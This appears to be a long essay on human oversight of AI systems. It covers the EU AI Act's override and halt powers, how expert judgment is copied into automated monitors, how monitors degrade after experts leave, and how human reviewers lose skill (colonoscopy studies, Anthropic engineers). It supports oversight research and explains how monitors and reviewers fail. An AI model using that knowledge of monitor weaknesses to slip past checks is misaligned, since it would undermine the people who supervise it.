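Testers can't delay anything unless somebody has given them the authority. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes one form of this authority, for people overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe halt. These clauses don't require overseers to give a reason first. For some biometric systems that identify people, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

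The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. All three matter for unexplained warnings. An overseer without competence will mostly raise false alarms, and one without authority will see the fault but be unable to act on it. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 also wouldn't settle a case like OpenAI's, because it covers overseeing a system in use, not deciding whether to release one.

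Formal authority to stop a system may not be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that an organisation could meet checklist items such as having a stop button and adequately training the overseer, yet still fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. Similarly, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this did not reflect reality.

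The Challenger teleconference suggests why people don't use such a power. After Thiokol's managers announced that they had changed their minds, someone at Marshall asked whether anybody had anything to add. The engineers who still objected said nothing. They later testified that they were intimidated, were used to leaving decisions to managers, and lacked the numbers they needed to object further. One more objection might have been enough to stop the launch. The engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected Thiokol to stick to its objection, or that Marshall's top decision-maker had been listing whom to call to stop the launch.

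After Columbia, the accident investigation board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Its members would not have to argue with a manager whose deadline they threatened. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that NASA rushed to design a new safety centre before the board had published its report, then discovered that the centre lacked the independence the board had in mind.

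The main argument against overseers acting without giving a reason is that the people affected may be entitled to one. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, much as platforms owe reasons to users whose posts they remove. Suppose an AI system recommends a job applicant and the overseer rejects her because something about her feels wrong. The overseer may have noticed a real problem or may be prejudiced, and the applicant has no stated reason to challenge. Delaying a software update for two days does not single anyone out in this way.

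It makes sense to let reviewers pause a release or a decision without giving a reason, but to require reasons for a final decision about a person. An overseer who feels uneasy about a job applicant could ask a second person to look at the application, and the employer would still owe the applicant an explanation of the result. A pause should have a time limit so that one stubborn reviewer can't hold up a release indefinitely. During the pause, someone could take the reviewer through specific examples to find out what the reviewer had noticed, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses.

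If the investigation finds nothing, the chance of a fault in the example above falls from 24% to about 14%, still nearly three times the usual 5%. A company that can quickly withdraw a chatbot update could then reasonably release it to a few users and watch for trouble. Nobody can call back a shuttle after lift-off, so a 14% chance of losing the crew should be enough to stop the launch.

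## Copying an expert's judgment into an automated monitor

A good reviewer can review only so many items a day, and will eventually leave. To get more of the same judgment, an organisation can try to copy it into an automated monitor, which is software that judges items in place of a reviewer or ahead of one. Psychologists have known for over fifty years that such a copy can judge better than the person it was copied from.

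### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies to compare clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. He concluded that the formulas led to better decisions, as Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) recount in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*.

Such a formula can be fitted to past outcomes, like which patients recovered, or to the clinicians' own judgments, a method psychologists call bootstrapping. Lewis Goldberg fitted his 1970 regressions only to the clinicians' answers, and they were still more accurate than most of the clinicians they copied.

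The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer scores several hundred insurance claims for suspicion, and investigators later find out how much of each claim was invented. The cues are whatever the file records, such as the size of the claim and the age of the policy. A statistician fits one linear regression that predicts the truth from the cues, and another that predicts the reviewer's scores from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

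r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All five quantities are correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

- r is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the truth.
- Re is how well the first regression predicts the truth. It is low if the files contain few clues to which claims are false.
- Rs is how well the second regression predicts the reviewer's scores. Researchers call it consistency, because a reviewer who gives the same file a different score on another day can't have a perfect Rs.
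- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the reviewer gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is positive if the claims that worry the reviewer more than the second regression predicts also tend to be worse than the first regression predicts.

C therefore measures the valid judgment that a linear model misses. If the company replaces the reviewer with the second regression, Rs becomes 1, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same file. The term with C then drops out, leaving G·Re. The company removes the reviewer's inconsistency but also loses anything useful that the reviewer noticed and the regression did not.

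Suppose that Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and G = 0.95. The model of the reviewer then correlates with the truth at 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The reviewer's own correlation depends on C.

| C | Reviewer | Model of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The crossover at 0.31 depends on these numbers. If Re were only 0.4, a C of about 0.14 would be enough for the reviewer to beat the model, because the model's inputs would predict the outcome poorly and anything else the reviewer noticed would matter more. A very consistent reviewer is also harder to beat. With Rs at 0.95 and Re back at 0.7, the crossover falls to 0.15.

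### How much the linear model misses

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated with the truth at 0.55, and the models of those people at 0.64. The average C was only 0.05. Given the other averages they report, a judge would need a C of about 0.35 to beat the model.

This probably understates what reviewers know. When a paper did not report C, Karelaia and Hogarth set it to 0, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had generated their data. Many of the tasks also gave people a list of cues, which left little else to notice. C averaged 0.03 in those tasks and 0.13 in tasks where people had to work out the values of the cues, and often identify the cues, for themselves. Most reviewing is closer to the second kind. A nurse, for example, isn't given a list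 of the relevant features of an infant's appearance. Even so, 0.13 is well below 0.35.

Judges can have a lot of tacit knowledge and still have a low C, because C covers only the skill that the regression misses. Goldberg's regressions recovered weights that the clinicians had never stated, and the skill in using those weights is part of G. The low averages of C therefore suggest that software can copy much of experts' tacit knowledge.

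C also mixes two kinds of knowledge. A reviewer might combine the recorded cues in a way that a linear formula can't represent, for example by treating a large claim as suspicious only if the policy is new. A modern machine-learning model could learn that rule from enough examples. Or the reviewer might use a cue that isn't in the file, such as a claimant's hesitation on the telephone, which no model will learn to use until somebody records it. A company could sometimes record such a cue by asking the reviewer to rate how hesitant the claimant sounded, then using software to calculate how much the rating should count.

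Kaufmann and Wittmann report 39 comparisons, from medicine, business, education and psychology, between people and models that copied their judgment. The model did better in 28, worse in 10 and equally well in one. Most of the differences were smaller than 0.1. People had their biggest advantage when estimating a patient's IQ from a Rorschach inkblot test. Clinicians beat their models on this task by 0.14 and 0.17, but five students beat theirs by 0.19, so the advantage did not come from clinical expertise. The regressions behind these models were also fragile, because they used ten cues and only 30 patients. Across all the studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that experts are harder to replace than novices.

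### Four ways to build a monitor

A company can start by interviewing its experts and writing down their rules. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, notes that people who build expert systems have long found this difficult, because experts may not be able to put the distinctions they see into words. The resulting monitor is built on the experts' beliefs about how they judge, which can differ from how they actually judge. Its advantage is that anyone can read and change the rules. Platforms that now give their written policies to language models have kept this advantage.

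Writing rules down can also expose problems in the experts' own standards. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit office that already had written assessment criteria. When its auditors worked with an AI model that applied the criteria, they found inconsistencies in them and refined them. In the procedure the paper proposes, a person who finds such an inconsistency adds a correction to the rules and reruns the case.

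A second method is distillation, or training a model to reproduce experts' verdicts from examples. Goldberg's regressions are a simple case. The model can avoid many of the experts' random slips, because slips in opposite directions tend to cancel out over many cases, but it will keep their systematic errors. If a reviewer always distrusts claims from one neighbourhood for no good reason, that prejudice will be present in every relevant training example, and nothing in the data will distinguish it from skill.

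The third method is to retrieve similar past cases and follow the experts' verdicts on them, as people do according to exemplar theory. If a reviewer makes random slips on 20% of cases, a monitor that copies the verdict on the single closest case will also be wrong 20% of the time. If it takes a majority vote among five equally relevant cases with independent slips, it will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Voting does not correct the prejudice against the neighbourhood, because all five verdicts share it. But staff can look up the cases behind a verdict, and can relabel them, as the experts at Xiaohongshu did after a change of policy.

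Weber and Taneja (2026), who work for the AI company Pheo, propose a system of this kind in *The Digital Apprentice*. It stores each correction that a professional makes to an AI system's work and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks, so a correction can take effect within hours without retraining. In their pilot, the average quality score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 out of 1 after the system turned the professional's material into a description of their method and style. A language model gave those scores, so they are weak evidence that a professional would be satisfied.

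Finally, a company can ignore the experts' verdicts and train the monitor on outcomes. In the lens model, Re is the correlation between the truth and a linear formula fitted to outcomes. It is 0.70 in the worked example, slightly better than the 0.67 for the copy of the reviewer. The gap is much wider in Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, which are 0.79 for Re, 0.64 for the copies and 0.55 for the people. Formulas do better on the data they were fitted to than on new data, so some of that advantage would disappear in use.

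Training a monitor on outcomes is therefore better than training it on an expert's judgments when the outcomes are plentiful and trustworthy. But any errors in the records will carry over to the monitor. If a retailer records every blocked payment as fraud, its model will learn to keep blocking the honest customers it blocked by mistake. Outcomes may also take years to arrive, as with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some judgments, such as whether a joke was acceptable, have no later outcome to check them against.

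### A copy of radiologists' first impressions

Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can't say what gives them a bad feeling about it, but software can partly predict the feeling. For *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023), researchers chose 13 readers because their first impressions had been accurate and reliable in an earlier experiment. The readers rated 4,191 mammograms after half-second views, and the researchers averaged the 13 ratings of each image to reduce noise.

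A computer then measured 130 features of brightness and texture across the whole breast. From these, a model learned to separate the quarter of images with the highest average ratings from the quarter with the lowest. On images left out of its training, it had an AUC of 0.79. A separate model, for images taken two years before a cancer diagnosis that showed no visible signs of it, reached 0.83. The most useful measurements mainly described how widely and how unevenly brightness varied across the breast. Part of the readers' impression can therefore be expressed in numbers, even though the readers could not have supplied those numbers themselves. Both AUCs would have been lower if the researchers had included the middle half of the images, which are harder to tell apart.

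These AUCs show how well the software predicts the readers, not how well it predicts cancer. The researchers also report how many images of each kind fell into the top and bottom quarters, so we can work out what a perfect copy of the readers would achieve.

| Kind of image | Among the most abnormal-looking quarter | Among the least abnormal-looking quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer confirmed by biopsy | 59% | 8% |
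| No visible signs, two years before diagnosis | 12% | 29% |
| Normal, with a clear mammogram two years later | 11% | 35% |

A monitor that perfectly reproduced these readers' impressions and flagged the top quarter would catch 12% of the women with no visible signs who later developed cancer, but it would also flag 11% of the women who stayed healthy. The impression is a little more informative when an image looks especially normal, since fewer of the future patients had such images. A hospital that wants early warnings would do better to train its software on later diagnoses, perhaps with the predicted impression as another input.

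### A copy of the best customer-support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the chat tool that gave workers the strategies of their more skilled colleagues. The study covered about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of whom answered technical questions by chat for a software company. The tool's developers trained it on past conversations, along with data on which agents were top performers and how the conversations ended. Because it was trained on both experts and outcomes, the tool could favour habits that the best agents had and that tended to solve customers' problems, without those agents having to explain what they did.

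Novices' messages became more like those of skilled agents. Agents who had been using the software also seem to have learned from it, since during outages they still did better than they had before they got it. The quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly, possibly because the software offered them a blend of what good agents usually do, which would improve on a novice's judgment but not on theirs.

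The agents could ignore any suggestion they disliked. An automated monitor that approves or rejects items by itself lacks that safeguard, so a copy of an expert's judgment that is good enough to advise people may not be good enough to replace them.

### Research proposals that models judge badly

An expert's judgment is harder to copy when experts barely agree and no outcome shows who is right. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) created *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals that a model had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

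Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on 77% of these pairs, and on 83% of the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

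The best model, Fable 5, matched the chosen answer 60% of the time. The others scored between about 41% and 60%, and with so few pairs, almost all of those scores are consistent with guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues also gave five models the researchers' scoring guide and examples of their past judgments. The guide raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60%, while examples alone raised it to 54%. Kimi K3 reached 66% with both. Opus 5 fell from 46% to 35% with examples alone. The models' written justifications suggest that examples were of limited use because the models often just looked for techniques that particular researchers tended to like, which is a poor substitute for the researchers' reasons for liking them.

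Some of the models' errors had a simpler cause. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to worry much about this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

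Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE*, unlike the models, had talked to each other. One author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the 77% measures agreement with the researchers, not success. A model with better judgment than the researchers would score lower whenever it disagreed with them. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) avoids this by treating researchers' own choices of what to study next as a point of comparison, not as correct answers. The tested models repeatedly moved towards scaling up or generalising the existing work. The comparison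 shows that their taste differs from the researchers', but not whose taste is better.

Models seem to do much better when they are scored on results. *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to reach a given result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Designing experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem is worth studying, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they fit the view that models acquire judgment more easily when it can be checked against a result.

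*TASTE* tested models that had not been trained on the researchers' verdicts, so their failure doesn't show that distillation would fail. Spangher and colleagues found that models trained directly on people's verdicts predicted better than models limited to stated criteria, which suggests that distillation might work better. To try it here, a laboratory would need thousands of judgments from people who agree more often than these researchers did at first.

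### When the experts have left

An automated monitor can keep using the weights it learned from experts long after they leave. This is useful as long as the right weights stay the same. Suppose fraudsters change their methods, and the G of the model in the earlier example falls from 0.95 to 0.6. The model's correlation with the truth drops from 0.67 to 0.42, even though it is just as consistent as before. A reviewer who had adapted and recovered a G of 0.9 would have a correlation of about 0.55, with the same Rs as before and a C of 0.1. The company would not notice the model's decline if it only checked the model against the departed experts' old verdicts.

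Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons why a copy's judgments may diverge from the expert's. The expert's approach may have changed, which calls for new examples; the software may have got worse, which calls for restoring an earlier version; or the organisation may have changed what it counts as good work, which calls for a new scoring guide. Once the experts have left, nobody can observe how their approach would have changed. If the monitor was trained on outcomes, the company can still compare the monitor's predictions with new outcomes. That check isn't available for a monitor of hate speech or research proposals, so the company needs people who can supply fresh verdicts.

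These people should judge items without seeing the monitor's answer. Otherwise their answers may drift towards it, as happened with Shi and colleagues' raters, and the new labels would partly reflect the monitor's verdicts. A random sample of 200 items a month would reveal a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%, because chance would rarely move the figure by more than about five points. The sample would be much less useful for finding failures that the monitor missed. If only 1% of items are bad, it will contain about two of them, so the company should also sample items that the monitor only just approved.

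A falling number of corrections is weak evidence that a monitor is improving because, as Weber and Taneja point out, it can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to find out which is happening.

### Whether the experts agreed to it

Interviewing experts requires their cooperation, but a company that trains a monitor on reviewers' verdicts may already have years of them on file. It can then copy the reviewers' judgment without telling them. In their slogan, TikTok's striking moderators in Berlin asked for pay, but didn't ask the company to remove what its machines had learned from their work.

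Researchers have usually been more careful. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten researchers specifically to supply judgments, told them the purpose, paid them professional rates and published their comments only anonymously. The readers in the first-impression study also gave informed consent. Weber and Taneja argue that a company must establish its legal right to observe professionals before it starts recording, and must consider the other people in the room. For example, recording a doctor at work also records the patient.

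An employer could reply that it has already paid for the verdicts, and that companies have always turned experienced employees' knowledge into manuals. This is a reasonable defence of using the records to train new staff or catch mistakes. It is weaker when the copy replaces the people whose judgment it copies, since they agreed a wage for making decisions and probably did not expect those decisions to make them redundant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether workers should be paid for the data they provide. In their study, the best agents supplied the most valuable examples and benefited least from the tool.

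Pooling many people's verdicts makes each person harder to identify, but doesn't settle who should be paid. Retrieval reveals more about individuals, because the system may show a colleague exactly how a named reviewer decided a case. The models in *TASTE* also picked up individual researchers' preferences from a few examples.

A company that copies its reviewers' judgment without their consent may end up with a worse monitor. Reviewers who expect the software to take their jobs have little reason to label difficult cases carefully or to mention cues that only they know. Asking for permission won't help much if they think they would lose their jobs for refusing. Guaranteed paid work checking the monitor would give them a better reason to cooperate and would also provide the fresh verdicts the monitor needs, but it would use up part of the savings that made the copy attractive.

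## Endoscopists whose detection fell after working with AI

An organisation that uses people to check its software depends on their judgment staying good. The best-known evidence that this judgment may decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can remove them during the examination. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen in real time.

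*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one adenoma or cancer in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

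| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

Doctors call this figure the adenoma detection rate. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop or die from bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly the endoscopist inspects the bowel.

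At the rates in the Polish study, endoscopists would find adenomas in 60 fewer people per 1,000. But they found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate as before (62 per 1,000 colonoscopies, then 63). The study was too small to rule out a rise or fall of almost half in that rate.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Workload is the most obvious candidate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Endoscopists may have been rushing, but the study has no data on how long they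 spent inspecting each bowel. Rushing would also help explain why the detection rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

The second group of patients also included a larger share of men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They could not fully adjust for why patients needed a colonoscopy, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

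The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Regression to the mean may explain some of that, but it is a less convincing explanation for a decline at all four centres.

Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work, fairly, as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. If the fall was real, it also affects how to read earlier trials of AI. In the Polish study, AI seemed to raise detection by about 3 percentage points compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but detection with AI was still about 3 points below the endoscopists' own earlier rate.

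The endoscopists may have searched less carefully after working with AI, since doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which physicians found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

In one of the letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer the kinder interpretation that endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This could be a sensible division of labour when AI is available, but without it nobody takes over the part the endoscopist has stopped doing.

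### Norway and Japan found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
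|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists may be temporary, since they were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work.

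The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The experienced endoscopists got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to depend on it. The less experienced ones had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. The measure also ignores the smallest growths. The uncertainty range for the experienced group is still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in Poland.

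A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with a temporary effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, endoscopists did some colonoscopies with AI and some without during the same period, but their unaided detection did not decline, and those who started with high rates continued to improve. However, three years of ordinary practice might have offset some harm from the AI, and the study had no group who never used it.

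The letter in *Endoscopy* points to a more worrying result in the Japanese data. Endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without AI as with it, and also more large adenomas. The letter suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but patients weren't randomly assigned to rooms, so differences between the patients may account for part of it. Cancers are usually easier to see than small adenomas, so I would not assume that endoscopists using AI overlooked half of them.

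### Losing a skill and never learning it

Deskilling means losing a skill one already has. The clearest example in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a report for *Nature*, predates today's AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

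A newcomer who uses AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers, none of whom knew Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with it. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

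The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI made more mistakes and probably learned from fixing them.

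Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, grouped 24 of them by their habits. The 12 who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12, who asked it to explain things, averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. But people chose their own approach, and the more curious or capable engineers may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered months later.

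Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe considerable evidence of the same pattern with older technology. When people can store information in a computer while learning it, they are less likely to remember it, partly because they put in less effort.

People can also rely on AI without having lost a skill or failed to develop one. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks. AI improved their work on most tasks, but on a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer than people without it. They may have been able to solve the problem alone. The same may be true of the crowd workers who corrected fewer of an AI's errors after seeing its suggestions.

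To find deskilling, researchers have to compare a person's unaided work before and after a period with AI. To find out whether newcomers are learning, they have to compare the unaided work of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it. Overreliance appears only when the AI is present and wrong. The Polish study made the before-and-after comparison, but a loss of skill and a habit of searching less would look the same in its results.

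### Why the loss may go unnoticed

An organisation normally sees the combined results of people and AI. Suppose an AI system catches 90% of faults and a reviewer catches 60% of those it misses. The table shows what happens if the reviewer's skill halves, and then if the organisation also installs a better AI system.

| Situation | Caught by the AI | Reviewer's share of the rest | Caught in total |
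|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| Reviewer's skill halves | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| Company also improves the AI | 95% | 30% | 96.5% |

The total ends up slightly higher than at the start, although the reviewer has lost half their ability to catch what the AI misses. The company would discover this loss only if the AI stopped working or began to miss more faults.

An editorial reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that AI could also become a crutch for trainees, hiding their lack of skill until the AI was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues more broadly that current data on AI use are much more informative about how people use the skills they have than about whether they are forming new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

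### Supervising Claude with fading skills

People who build AI worry about this too. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude safely requires the coding skills they may lose by using it. One worried more about being unable to oversee Claude's work than about being unable to code alone.

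A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "smart in the dangerous way", like a proposal from a very talented junior colleague. It took experience to recognise the problem. Another engineer explained that tracking down a bug by hand means reading a lot of code unrelated to it, which teaches the engineer how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the bug, so the engineer doesn't learn this. Senior staff also said that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions, so they had fewer chances to pass on what they knew.

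Not everyone agreed. One engineer admitted to losing skills but thought they could come back if needed. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes programmers will someday return to working without AI. The survey collected opinions from employees who knew their answers weren't anonymous, and it did not test anyone's skills.

Medicine offers some support for the optimists. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A skill can become obsolete when better technology lets people handle the emergencies that once required it. But people will need to be able to catch an AI system's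 mistakes until those mistakes are harmless or something else catches them.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. The most popular suggestion is regular practice without AI, which Van de Sande and colleagues recommend and some of Anthropic's engineers already do. But the Polish endoscopists did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the system arrived, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule. If AI caused their decline, working without AI on alternate days did not prevent the decline.

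Practice may only help with feedback. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so another session without AI can reinforce a careless habit. Practising on recorded examinations with known growths would show endoscopists what they had missed. Sessions might also need to be frequent, since novices who learned to sense abnormal mammograms had lost most of their gain about a week later.

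Another option is to have reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. This makes them practise on every case and keeps a record of their unaided performance. It is easy to arrange for a mammogram or an insurance claim, but harder in a colonoscopy, where the AI marks growths as the camera moves. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say that behavioural research suggests such techniques might restore critical thinking. That is a reason to test the techniques, but it doesn't show that they preserve a skill over months or years.

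The best evidence concerns the design of the AI itself, and it comes from people who are still learning. Tsipursky describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. An AI tutor designed to make students work through the problem raised practice scores by 127% and did no harm in the exam, though it didn't significantly improve exam results either. Customer-support agents are a more encouraging case, because they kept some of their gains when their AI tool was down. They had to adapt its suggestions to real customers and could see how each customer responded.

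Whatever remedy an organisation chooses, it has to measure unaided performance separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. Routine records may be too sparse for this. By the standard sample-size formula, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI is introduced and 820 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each in the three months after the AI arrived, so one person would take about six years to do 820. A hospital could pool its endoscopists' results, or test each of them on recordings that contain known growths. Such a test would measure whether they still recognise an adenoma, but not whether they still look behind every fold.

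## Passing judgment to successors in laser and weapons laboratories

Even reviewers who keep their skills eventually retire, and their successors have to learn the job. A manual would be enough if experts could write down everything they know. Harry Collins studied whether they can among physicists building lasers, where it is easy to tell if someone has learned the skill because a new laser either works or doesn't.

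### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

A Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building one spread to seven British laboratories. He interviewed the people involved there and at five North American laboratories.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working TEA laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Those who did build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Who taught them also mattered. Twice, people told Collins they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

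In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the papers left out. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy component on the bench. That is consistent with the diagram, but it makes the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the component close to the top electrode.

Instructions can also be too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly into shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought that the first British laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its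 neighbour. A reviewer who inherits a rulebook may have the same difficulty in telling which rules matter.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret. The laboratories competed with one another, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said its articles contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visitors often got truthful answers but no information they hadn't thought to ask for. This was relational knowledge, which the physicists could have shared if they had wanted to. But attempts failed even after open visits, which secrecy doesn't explain. The experienced laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, so they could not have listed everything that mattered.

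The first builders had no teacher, and two European laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians in developing a more advanced version. Contact with an expert therefore isn't strictly necessary, but it can spare a successor from rediscovering everything.

### Trust before success

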